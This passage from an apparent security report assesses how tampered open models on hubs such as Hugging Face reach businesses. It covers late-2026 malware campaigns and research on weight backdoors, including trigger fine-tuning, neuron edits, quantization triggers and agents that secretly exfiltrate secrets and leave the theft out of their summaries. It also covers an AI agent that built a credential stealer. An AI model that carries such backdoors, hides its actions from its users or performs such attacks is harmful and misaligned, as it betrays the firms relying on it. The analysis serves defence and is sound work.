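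ModelShield found nothing malicious among 30,000 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, or 10,000 on Kaggle, a site owned by Google. At Hugging Face's rate, it would have found about 12 on ModelScope and four on Kaggle, so the difference is probably real. But most finds on Hugging Face were not live attacks, and researchers may prefer to test there. If live malware were equally common on all three sites, the expected number on ModelScope and Kaggle together would still be less than one. Finding none is therefore weak evidence that a firm would be safer on either site. A few months later, attackers were using ModelScope as well.

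### The attacks of late 2026

#### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The campaign with the clearest evidence of real victims began in September 2026. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face, published through seven accounts (Antipov, 2026, *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*). The attacker presented them as small Qwen2 test models to target people who run AI models on servers with powerful graphics processors. Loading one with trust_remote_code turned on ran the attacker's program before any model had loaded.

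The most popular repository contained no real model. Its script installed a cryptominer, a program that uses someone else's computer to earn cryptocurrency, and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the accounts involved in the first wave, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, including 28,412 for the most popular one. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or roughly 16 cents per download. That is very little for a program meant to run continuously on expensive processors, so probably most downloads never led to a working infection or the owners noticed quickly.

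Pluto Security observed nine machines, apparently in one computing cluster, start mining at the same time. They stopped after about six minutes, possibly because an administrator intervened. No report has named the owner, which may have been a business or a university, but few dental practices or property managers have a cluster like that. Of these cases, this one comes closest to confirmed harm to an organisation, and the known damage was a few minutes of stolen computing.

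#### Altered templates from Mir2k and timdedid

An account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on Hugging Face on 22 November 2026. ThreatRoundup reports that 12 were empty and named after models expected soon, presumably so the attacker could fill them when people started searching. The other two offered GGUF files of "uncensored" models, altered to answer requests the originals would refuse. Each of those two files had a Windows program attached to the end.

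The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user pasted that command into PowerShell, the Windows tool for typed commands, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and ran it. The program could steal passwords saved in a browser, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency.

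Loading the model alone did not trigger the attack. The two files had 1,946 downloads by 27 November, and anyone who downloaded them before the change got the hidden program but not the template that would start it. Even after the change, the attack worked only if the user ran an unexplained command. Some people would, particularly if they had asked the model for technical help and the command looked like part of the answer.

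The other three models, from an account called timdedid, had a combined 482 downloads. They were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with the template described earlier, which included an instruction for agents to download and run a script when the user typed "What is". The attack could work only if the user had connected the model to a tool that could run commands. Nobody recovered the script, so its purpose is unknown.

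According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. However, one of the timdedid files was still available that day from Ollama's site, where it had 173 downloads. Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies on other sites or on users' computers.

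Neither account is known to have harmed a business. Düzgün refers to more than 2,400 "victims" in the title but explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Someone who downloaded a file may never have run the command or connected an agent.

#### A credential stealer built by an AI agent

On 24 November JFrog found a supposed Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys. ThreatRoundup reports that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The agent was ARTEX, a system for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

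The program ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload. It collected the secrets there, including the agent's OpenAI key and a database password, and posted them publicly on Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, now under another name, published a second malicious model that searched for settings that seemed to belong to a particular system for running models on servers.

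Both models relied on trust_remote_code. The first also had malicious pickle files and a template that tried to run code on the computer, but current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block those two methods by default. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two were malicious models presented as real ones. Nine were experiments, and the other two had names suggesting they were for stolen data. JFrog found no sign that the program had collected anything from a real victim, so no business is known to have been harmed.

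The speed of the second attempt matters more than the mistake. If an agent can produce and publish a new attack in an afternoon, deleting accounts becomes a less effective defence. So far this is one clumsy example, and it isn't clear how much a person helped.

#### What the downloads mean for an ordinary firm

The share of uploads that are malicious is a poor guide to the danger for a business because downloads are so unevenly distributed. One convincing imitation can matter more than a hundred test files that nobody wants. The fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found in May had over 200,000 downloads, about 85% of the total for the 2026 attacks described here that have a known download count.

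The repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter was also the one most likely to attract an ordinary firm. A dental practice worried about patient records, for example, might well try something with that name. The other attackers mostly targeted people who wanted uncensored models or ran specialised AI servers.

But download counts can be badly misleading. In the continued ModelShield scan, Ali and Case found a malicious imitation of MiniLM, a small language model, within an hour of its upload, when it already had 126 downloads. Few people could have discovered a stranger's new model that quickly, so most of the downloads were probably made by automated programs, which may copy or scan a file without loading it. If most of the downloads in the larger counts were also automated, those counts greatly overstate how many people were exposed.

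In all of these cases, the attackers used their own accounts to publish imitations or altered copies of other people's models. None of them changed a file in a well-known developer's official repository. An attacker broke into Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026, but the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

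## Backdoors built into the weights

A model in the safest file format, with an unaltered chat template, can still have a backdoor in its weights. An attacker can put it there by training the model on examples of the hidden behaviour or by editing a few weights directly. Researchers can now do either in an afternoon on modest equipment. They measured their high success rates in laboratories, though, and these may not hold in an office, because a model is often compressed, given a new prompt format and sometimes trained further before it is used there.

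### Training on normal and triggered examples

Companies and hobbyists often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the answers they want. An attacker does the same with two kinds of examples. Some lack the trigger and show a normal answer. The others contain the trigger and show an answer that includes the payload. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, write the attacker's goal as one combined error to minimise. In simplified notation:

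$$
L(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{normal}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)
$$

Here *θ* is the model's weights, and *α* sets how much the triggered examples count. The original model already handles the normal examples well, so the first term starts low and rises if training disturbs those answers. The second term starts high, so training favours changes that alter the triggered answers and leave the rest alone. As a result, a backdoored model can look very much like the original.

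In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, a harmless backdoor that made it answer in German when a message mentioned the name Michael. The training data contained no German, only lists of numbers. The lists for requests from "Michael" came from a copy of the model instructed to answer in German, and the rest came from the ordinary model. Such lists can pass a habit from one copy of a model to another, even though a reader would see only numbers. After training on 5,000 of Michael's lists and 100,000 others, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or no name.

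With Michael's 5,000 lists alone, the model never answered in German, even to Michael. Adding clean data had created the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which in outline looks like this:

$$
s = a \cdot (\text{number task}) + b \cdot (\text{Michael})
$$

Each bracket is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and *s* is the tendency to answer in German. Michael's lists have both features, so they only require *a* + *b* to be about 1. If training puts nearly all of that on *a*, an everyday question from Michael scores close to 0 because it involves no number task. The other lists have the number task but no tendency toward German, so they push *a* toward 0, and *b* has to rise to about 1.

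The effect also appeared with worse behaviour, though more weakly. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on simple tasks, with a system message that told it only to satisfy the grading script. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, 15.7% of answers under that system message were misaligned (broadly, hostile or harmful), compared with 6.7% without clean examples. The share didn't change under an ordinary system message. A rate of 15.7% is too low for a thief to rely on, but someone who tests a suspicious data set by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is safe. Ordinary firms seldom train models, so this is mainly a problem for the people who publish the adapted models that firms download.

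In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured how many triggered examples a more dangerous backdoor needs. They trained 161 versions of a Qwen model with about 4 billion weights, trying to make it send out the user's credentials once the date reached 2026. No version trained on fewer than 750 triggered examples learned to do this reliably, and success became common only at about 1,000. The share of triggered examples in the training data had no consistent effect on whether the model learned the backdoor.

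The share of triggered examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When triggered examples outnumbered normal ones, only 7 of 27 successfully backdoored models kept their misfires to 2% or less of ordinary requests, compared with 31 of 36 otherwise. Near the threshold, four runs that used the same mix of data and differed only in their random starting point had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. None of this is much of an obstacle, because a language model can write a thousand examples cheaply, but an attacker does have to test the result.

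Mada, who trained a backdoor triggered by Linux kernel code, notes that a general concept like this is harder to train as a trigger than a fixed phrase, because the model has to combine many small cues and may learn the wrong one.

### Editing a few weights

The other method needs little or no training. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units, or neurons, which add their contributions to a running total from which the model eventually picks its next word:

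$$
\text{contribution of the layer} = \sum_n a_n(x)\,w_n
$$

Here *aₙ(x)* is the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *wₙ* is the direction it pushes the total. Some neurons barely affect the output on ordinary text. An attacker can rewrite one of these so that it stays inactive until the trigger appears, then pushes the total strongly toward one chosen word.

Suppose a prankster rewrote three such neurons in the property manager's model so that the word "umbrella" in an email made it write "Enjoy the sunshine". In emails without that word, the activity of those three neurons stays near zero, so they add almost nothing to the sum. The billions of other weights are unchanged, so the tenant gets almost exactly the reply the original model would have written.

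In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) did something similar to models that control computers. One was Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an Nvidia model that works through typed commands. Using 23 example sessions, they edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in its last layer. The model then predicted the whole payload, a harmless test command, in at least 98.8% of cases with the trigger present, and the payload never appeared without it.

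A Qwen model with 27 billion weights was harder to control. The attack worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. The edited model remained nearly as capable, completing 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with the original's 41, a difference that could easily be chance. All these attack success rates come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked what the model would write next instead of letting it act.

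Expert knowledge is becoming less of a barrier to such attacks. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with discovering their central idea on its own in February 2026. In *TrojanMaxxing* (2026), AI agents themselves edited models that read images, including ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks images for unsafe content. One agent edited ShieldGemma's last layer to force a verdict of "safe", while another made the model process the image as a blank grey picture whenever the trigger appeared.

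Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, made an even smaller edit. In 332 seconds, Tanveer, who also works for Microsoft, changed roughly 5,600 of the 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%) in Phi-2, a Microsoft model. The trigger then made the model write a short marker word. On eight ordinary test prompts, the edited model's most likely next word matched the original's at every point Tanveer checked. But the model executed no action. Making it write the marker took 300 steps of adjustment, and an attempt to make it write a longer request to a tool still hadn't succeeded after 10,000.

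Phi-2 was also an unusually favourable case. Tanveer tried 18 models, and 11 of them wrote the exact marker under at least one setting. Tanveer compared six edited models closely with their originals, and only Phi-2 stayed within the limit set for changes to ordinary behaviour. Phi-4-mini, another Microsoft model, wrote the marker but became almost useless at predicting ordinary text, which a user would notice immediately. A direct edit can leave normal behaviour almost unchanged, but the attacker has to find one that does.

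### From text to action

A backdoored model can harm a firm only if its output misleads a person or takes the exact form that an agent program accepts as a command, so a marker word alone does no harm.

Wei and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model insert an attacker's link when it reads text in a particular style. The intended victim is a company whose model processes emails or support tickets, because anyone can send it the trigger. Every model in this test inserted the link at least 97% of the time when the text imitated biblical English, and in no more than 2.5% of ordinary cases. A criminal could send the property manager an email in this style, and the model would put the link in its draft reply. But that reply would go back to the criminal, and the link does harm only if it reaches someone else. Wei and colleagues suggest it could reach them in a summary for an employee or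 in a saved reply that the firm uses again.

A backdoor can do more harm when the model acts as an agent. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026), who both work for JFrog, trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B that stole a secret from the computer at the start of any conversation in which the model could run commands. They also describe an experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery, in which a trigger phrase made a model direct OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to run a script that stole a project's secrets.

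| Experiment | Model | Reported effort | Success with the trigger | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer | Phi-2 | 332 seconds | Exact marker in the scored output | The model wrote one short marker |
| Zeng and colleagues | Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 23 example sessions | At least 98.8% | The model predicted a test command in recorded sessions |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | At least 750 triggered examples for the smaller model | At least 99.6% | The model wrote a command to upload credentials |
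| Haryati and Zychlinski | Qwen3-8B | About three hours on one Apple computer | 20 of 20 trials with instructions meant to suppress it | The command ran and the secret left the test machine |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | Under $50 | 100%, according to Haryati and Zychlinski | A coding agent ran a script that sent out secrets |

The effort in the third column leaves out failed attempts and the work of getting anyone to download the result.

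The backdoored model in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment usually completed the user's real task as well as carrying out the theft. At the standard setting, its replies never mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the unaltered model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The backdoored model had learned from example replies that didn't mention the command, without being rewarded for the omission. A firm that reads only its agent's summaries would therefore not find out about the upload.

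Benchmarks would have been little help either. Across 18 benchmarks, the backdoored versions of the larger model scored about the same as the original, while the backdoored versions of the smaller model scored about six points lower.

The date trigger helps an attacker because nobody has to type anything to set it off, and a firm that tries the model out before that date will probably see nothing wrong. But the model reads the date from its system message, so a tester can enter a later one, as the researchers did. They also detected backdoored models on ordinary prompts by making the answers more random, which occasionally produced the upload command. A date trigger also makes every copy in use start misbehaving at about the same time, so somebody is more likely to notice and warn other users.

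Haryati and Zychlinski ran the most thorough test of a harmful action. The model's commands actually ran, in isolated containers, and the researchers counted a theft only if they could reconstruct the planted secret from records on their own server. The theft worked even when a firewall blocked nearly all other network traffic, and with a secret they created after training. In a plain chat window the model behaved normally because it had no way to run commands, so a contractor who tested it only by chatting would have found nothing wrong. The attack works only if the agent program runs the command without asking anyone, can reach a valuable secret, and has some route out to the internet.

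Two of Zeng's co-authors also worked with Minnich and colleagues on the November warning about coding agents. Laboratory work has clearly gone beyond strange sentences, but the agents in these experiments are closer to a programmer's assistant than to a model that drafts letters for a dental practice.

### Compression and unfamiliar software

The property manager's GGUF file is a compressed copy, so a backdoor planted in the full-size model has to survive rounding. Compression replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of permitted values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a change from 0.31 to 0.33 disappears, because both become 0.3. In one set of Tanveer's tests, three edited models wrote the exact marker before simulated rounding and none did afterwards, whether the rounding left 8 bits per weight or 4. The rounding may have erased the edits in this way. The simulation was simpler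 than the methods people use, and Tanveer did not test real GGUF files.

Other edits were more durable. In *TrojanMaxxing*, compression mostly either left the backdoor working or ruined the model for normal use. An attacker can also compress the model first, check that the backdoor still works, and publish that copy.

Compression can also act as the trigger. *AGENTQ* (2026) describes an agent backdoor that has a 0% success rate in the full-size model and becomes active only after compression. Checking only the full-size version doesn't activate such a backdoor, as *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out. The volunteer who compresses the file could be honest and still pass on a working attack. Researchers have built attacks of this kind for GGUF and other common formats, according to *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026). That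 paper's own attack uses only an adapter, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the victim will compress the model. Different processors also round calculations slightly differently, so in principle the type of chip could be a trigger too.

A firm can address part of this risk by testing the exact file it will use. Testing may not reveal the backdoor if it also needs a particular phrase or date to activate.

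Attackers also have to account for the program around the model, because agent programs expect commands in different formats and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of the 27-billion-weight Qwen model to handle many formats. With an agent program whose format was new to it, the model predicted the exact command in 40% of cases. With two programs whose formats it had seen, the rates were 26% and 75%. An unfamiliar format is therefore not much protection, although the attack can also fail when the format is familiar.

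Haryati and Zychlinski's adapter worked in all five formats they had trained it on, even without a system message. ProjectDiscovery and Goldberg each targeted an existing agent program, so they knew what format it would accept. A real attacker could do the same with the most popular program. Plain-text payloads don't have to match a program's format. Wei and colleagues' link kept appearing when they used the models for tasks that hadn't been part of the backdoor training.

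### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Researchers have worried about buyers inheriting backdoors since the early studies of image recognition. *BadNets*, which Gu and colleagues published in 2019, describes a hidden rule that made a model misclassify pictures containing a small patch. Anyone who later used the model inherited the rule. A contractor might hope to remove any such backdoor by fine-tuning a downloaded model on the firm's own letters.

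In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied backdoors in modern language models by training them to misbehave when the prompt contained a cue, such as a particular year. The backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, including further examples of good behaviour, rewards for good behaviour, and practice on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop other defences. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), by Huang, Puri and colleagues, notes that the provocative prompts may have backfired by teaching the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

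Ordinary fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does not directly change how the model responds to the trigger. The backdoor disappears only if training happens to disturb the weights it depends on. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports a partial loss of this kind. Its trigger is the length of the input, and its payload reveals the system message, which may contain a firm's private instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles, the attack still worked about 40% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can try several times. The model sorted 91.55% of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without a backdoor, so its accuracy on the new task did not reveal the problem.

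Huang and colleagues had more success when they deliberately tried to remove backdoors. They gave Qwen3-8B backdoors that made it transfer money, change a password or email an outsider in simulated banking and office tasks. The simulation checked whether the harmful action took place, and at first it did nearly every time the trigger appeared. Then, acting as a defender who didn't know that trigger, the researchers trained in a second, harmless backdoor with a trigger they chose, hoping it would overwrite the first.

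Across 115 experiments, that step erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Among the rest, the old trigger most often began to set off the new, harmless response. Training the model to ignore the known trigger then removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. Attackers can make the first step less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four, that first step erased only about 36% of them.

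This is encouraging for specialists, but an ordinary business won't plant a second backdoor in its own model. The original backdoors also weren't built to withstand cleaning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes attacks designed to last through several rounds of later training, first on clean examples of the original task and then on programming and mathematics. A firm that adapts a stranger's model to its own work should assume any backdoor may still be there.

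### The record outside the laboratory

As far as public reports show, nobody has confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of any model outside research, and the public examples are demonstrations. The best known is PoisonGPT. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, showing that a stranger could publish such a model. Zeng and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and note that it performed normally on standard benchmarks. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes another demonstration, BadSeek, a Qwen coding model with changes to its first layer. Anyone can download BadSeek, and its author explains what is wrong with it.

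Security researchers would have good reason to mention a real case of a backdoor in a model's weights if they knew of one. Haryati and Zychlinski cite malicious pickle files found on public hubs, but for backdoors in weights they cite experiments and demonstrations. Semgrep also concedes that public evidence is lacking.

This is weaker evidence than a thorough search that found nothing. The malspark scan couldn't have found a backdoor in the weights, which are much harder to check than templates. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for their own kind of edit, and it wrongly flagged three of 31 clean models. At that rate, scanning the 2.1 million models on Hugging Face would produce about 200,000 false alarms.

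The lack of cases could therefore mean that these attacks are rare or that nobody sees them. Banerjee, writing about the sabotage of AI systems, cautions that the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about, because victims don't like to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to publicise one.

That argument is strongest for spying and for payloads that look like ordinary mistakes. If a model gives a tenant the wrong deposit figure once a month, the property manager will probably blame the model's general unreliability. Theft is harder to hide, though some cases could have been recorded under the wrong cause, such as a phishing email or a malicious document the agent had read.

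For theft from ordinary businesses, rarity still seems the better explanation. The attackers of late 2026 had already uploaded tampered models that people downloaded, so they could have distributed backdoored weights the same way. They chose code and templates, which are easier to write. Code also starts working as soon as someone loads the model. Attackers could switch to weights if hubs get better at catching malicious code and templates, since a backdoor in the weights may now cost less than $50.

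The lack of known attacks before 2026 is also weak evidence that attacks will stay rare. For much of that time, a backdoored model on an office computer could only produce text. Agents that can read files and run commands have become widely used only recently, and they would make such a backdoor worth a thief's effort.

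## How many businesses run open models, and where they get them

Nobody seems to have published a count of businesses that run a tampered model. The scans of Hugging Face counted uploads, and download counts don't show how many downloaders were businesses. Any estimate has to start from how many firms run open models and whose copies they use.

### What the adoption figures measure

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). This figure covers AI of any kind, including chatbot subscriptions, so the share running an open model must be much smaller.

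Published figures for the use of open models range from 11% to 79%. Keenable's *There is no single open-vs-proprietary share*, an automatically generated compilation, traces them to their original publishers. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, surveyed about 500 US enterprise decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that open models made up 11% of their firms' AI use. Mozilla and the research company SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026 and found that 79% were using open models. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones and 21% used only closed ones.

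Both figures could be right. Suppose ten firms each send 100 requests a day to AI models, and eight of them each send 14 of those requests to an open model. Then 80% of the firms use open models, but open models handle about 11% of the requests.

The share of firms using open models matters more for judging exposure than the share of work those models do, because one tampered model can do harm even if a firm rarely uses it. But Mozilla and SlashData surveyed only developers who were adding AI to software, and just 51% of those using open models had reached production. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, reported a similarly high share, with 76% of its customers that used language models choosing at least one open model, often alongside closed ones. McKinsey and two foundations surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers and found that 63% of organisations used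 an open model.

Stated intentions are even less reliable. In August 2023 the AI company Predibase reported that nearly 77% of 150 executives and engineers either didn't use commercial language models beyond prototypes or didn't plan to. Three months later Menlo found that more than 85% of models in production were closed. The two surveys asked different people, but few firms seem to have acted on such plans.

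Menlo's estimate of the open share fell from 19% in 2024 to 11% in late 2025, but more recent figures from gateways have risen sharply. A gateway passes an application's requests to whichever model the developer chooses, so its owner can count the tokens. On one gateway, OpenRouter, open models averaged about 27% of tokens over the 13 months to November 2025. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1% in a later snapshot. On another gateway, the open share rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), and reached 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

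This surge has little to do with tampered downloads, because a firm that uses a model through a gateway doesn't download it. Vercel counts only four developers in its open-weight share (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai), all of which run their own models as a service.

Token counts can also rise without more firms using open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July for long agent tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor. Constellation Research notes that in June, when open models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, only about one in eight of its enterprise gateway customers had one in production. Open models' share of spending is lower than their share of tokens because they are cheap. They accounted for less than 4% of spending on Vercel's gateway in June and 8.6% in July.

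| Publisher | Period | Open models' share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Late 2025 | 11% | Enterprise AI use |
| OpenRouter | 13 months to November 2025 | About 27% | Tokens through its gateway |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 36% | Tokens through its gateway |
| Vercel | July 2026 | 8.6% | Spending through its gateway, at list prices |
| McKinsey and partners | Published in 2025 | 63% | Organisations using any open model |
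| Databricks | February 2023 to March 2024 | 76% | Customers with language models that chose at least one open model |
| Mozilla and SlashData | May 2026 | 79% | Developers adding AI to software who used any open model |

These groups consist of developers, technology leaders and customers of companies that sell AI infrastructure, all of whom are more likely to have tried an open model than the property manager's office or a dental practice.

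### JFrog's survey of larger firms

JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* includes a more direct question about where firms get their models. A research agency surveyed 1,508 IT staff in eight countries for JFrog in January and February 2026. Every respondent worked for an organisation with at least 1,000 employees and a software team of at least 50, so the survey excluded small businesses.

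In its summary, JFrog reports that 97% of organisations claim to have certified governance of their models, while 53% run models themselves and get them from Hugging Face and similar sites. JFrog found 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025.

The survey doesn't support the second half of that claim. JFrog asked for each firm's primary way of using models in the applications it was developing. About 23% ran proprietary models that they had trained themselves or had someone else train for them, 11% ran commercial models on their own machines, and 19% ran open models from sites such as Hugging Face. JFrog added the three to get 53%, but only the 19% clearly depended on a public hub. In a separate article, JFrog (2026) puts the share of organisations pulling models from Hugging Face at "nearly 1 in 5".

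The true share could be higher than 19%, because some of the proprietary models may have started as open ones, and some of the 43% of firms that mainly used a commercial API may also have run an open model. None of these answers shows that a firm downloaded any of the 495 malicious models. JFrog would be well placed to check, because its customers had 43,823 Hugging Face files stored on its platform at the end of 2025, up from 12,750 a year earlier.

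The 97% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the answers to the question itself, 55% of respondents said their firm had an automated list of approved models and 41% said it had a manually maintained one, for a total of 96%. JFrog points out that such a list is only "a list of names" if nobody scans the models on it. It's also unclear how much the respondents knew about their firms. In the same survey, 64% of top executives said their organisation used seven or more programming languages, compared with 35% of staff without management roles.

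### The routes into a firm

The 19% in JFrog's survey covers several ways of getting a model, and some firms use an open model without downloading anything.

| Route | What the firm runs itself | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| An API that serves an open model | Nothing | The developer and the company running the model |
| A cloud company's catalogue | The model, on rented machines | The developer, the cloud company and often the hub it copies from |
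| An official download | The model and any code that comes with it | The developer and the hub |
| A community copy or compressed version | The republished file, including its chat template | The developer, the hub and the volunteer |
| An adapter | A base model with extra weights added | The publishers of both, and the hub |
| A model inside a vendor's product | Whatever the vendor installed | The vendor and all its suppliers |

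When a firm uses a model through an API, malicious code in the model file would run on the provider's computers, not the firm's. The provider also chooses the file and the template, and a company with thousands of customers has more reason to check them than an IT contractor does. However, a backdoor in the weights would work just as well through an API, and one bad choice by the provider would affect all its customers at once.

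Constellation Research expects large firms to adopt open models faster through hosting services than by running the models themselves. One provider, Together AI, says its traffic grew from about 30 billion to more than 400 trillion tokens a month in nine months. These services are the safest way to avoid a stranger's model file, and their use is apparently growing very quickly, although Together AI has an interest in advertising its growth.

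Vendors' products are probably the most common way for small businesses to get open models, and the hardest to notice. A dental practice that buys software for reading X-rays may never learn that the software contains an open model. According to Hugging Face (2026), startups often use open models as default components. No survey seems to show how many of their customers know this.

### How downloads divide between official and community publishers

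*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) provides the best evidence on who publishes the copies people use. It draws on Hugging Face's internal download records, with duplicates removed. According to Hugging Face's summary, independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and at times exceeded half. Industry's share fell from around 70% to 37%. The independent publishers mostly compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models, like the volunteer whose GGUF file the property manager's contractor downloads.

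Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* that about 38% of the 220 million downloads of text-generating models in May 2025 were of derivatives, meaning models made from another model. Fine-tuned versions made up 22% of the 220 million and compressed versions 15%. Derivatives made up less than 1% of downloads of image-classifying models. A firm looking for a chatbot is therefore much more likely to end up with an altered copy than a firm looking for a model to sort photographs.

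The two measures don't match exactly, since developers also publish fine-tuned and compressed versions of their own models. But some community copies are downloaded nearly as often as the originals. One person's compressed version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, had 304,000 downloads that month, compared with 316,000 for Microsoft's own.

Adapters accounted for only 0.01% of text-generation downloads, or about 22,000, so the backdoored adapters that worry CrowdStrike would have reached few people as separate files. They could also reach users inside other downloads, because a publisher can merge an adapter into a model and upload the result as an ordinary fine-tuned version.

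Some independent publishers are well known. According to a passage from Hugging Face's August 2026 report, quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. The 39% for independent developers includes both accounts like Unsloth, which have a reputation to lose, and new accounts with copied descriptions, which don't.

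All these figures cover downloads by everyone, and businesses may behave differently. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with at most about 406 million weights, which people mostly use for jobs such as search and document tagging. Hugging Face also warns that activity on the hub doesn't measure API use, private deployments or overall market share (news.baeke.info, 2026, summarising the August report).

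### A rough estimate for ordinary firms

Combining these figures gives a rough idea of how many businesses run a stranger's copy. Suppose a quarter of firms use AI, 19% of those run an open model themselves, as in JFrog's survey, and 39% of those have a community copy, as in the download records:

$$
0.25 \times 0.19 \times 0.39 \approx 0.019
$$

The result is about 2% of businesses. This is probably too high for small firms, because the 19% comes from organisations with at least 50 people writing software, and the property manager has none. Another error lowers the estimate, because a firm that tries several models has several chances to pick a community copy.

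Out of a million businesses, about 19,000 would then have a copy uploaded by a stranger. If each of those firms had picked one upload at random, about 0.23 of them would have a live malicious model, at Ali and Case's rate of one live attack in 82,000 uploads. Even if the real risk were a hundred times higher, only about 23 of the million businesses would have one.

Firms don't choose models at random. According to Hugging Face, the 200 most popular models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads, while about half of all models have fewer than 200 downloads each. This concentration usually protects people, because they choose models that many others have already used, but it also benefits an attacker who gets a model among the most popular.

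The estimate covers only attacks of the kind Ali and Case could detect. It leaves out backdoors in the weights, for which nobody has a rate, some malware that works only on Windows, and models hidden inside vendors' products. Still, it suggests that a firm's risk depends much more on how it ends up with a particular model than on how risky the average upload is.

### How a firm ends up with the wrong model

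#### Lookalike names

Someone who mistypes or misreads a model's name can download an imitation. In 2025 researchers compared the names of about 1.02 million models on Hugging Face with those of the 100 most downloaded and found 1,574 that were suspiciously similar. About 10% of these models had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organisation accounts, the researchers found 302 with names close to another organisation's and judged about 5% of those clearly malicious.

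So most of the 1,574 were probably not attacks. People who republish a popular model naturally give the copy a similar name. These similar names also make it harder for a contractor to spot the few dangerous copies. The search covered imitations of only 100 models, so it would have missed a fake version of a less popular one.

In May 2026, a malicious Hugging Face repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter collected over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. These figures made the repository look safer than it was, but HiddenLayer thought they "were almost certainly artificially inflated".

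Software may also choose the model. According to news.baeke.info, coding agents now call Hugging Face directly, and Anthropic's Claude Code accounted for 44.4% of that traffic in July 2026. It isn't clear whether agents notice a lookalike model better or worse than people do, but a firm that leaves the search to an agent may never see the publisher's name.

#### Reused account names

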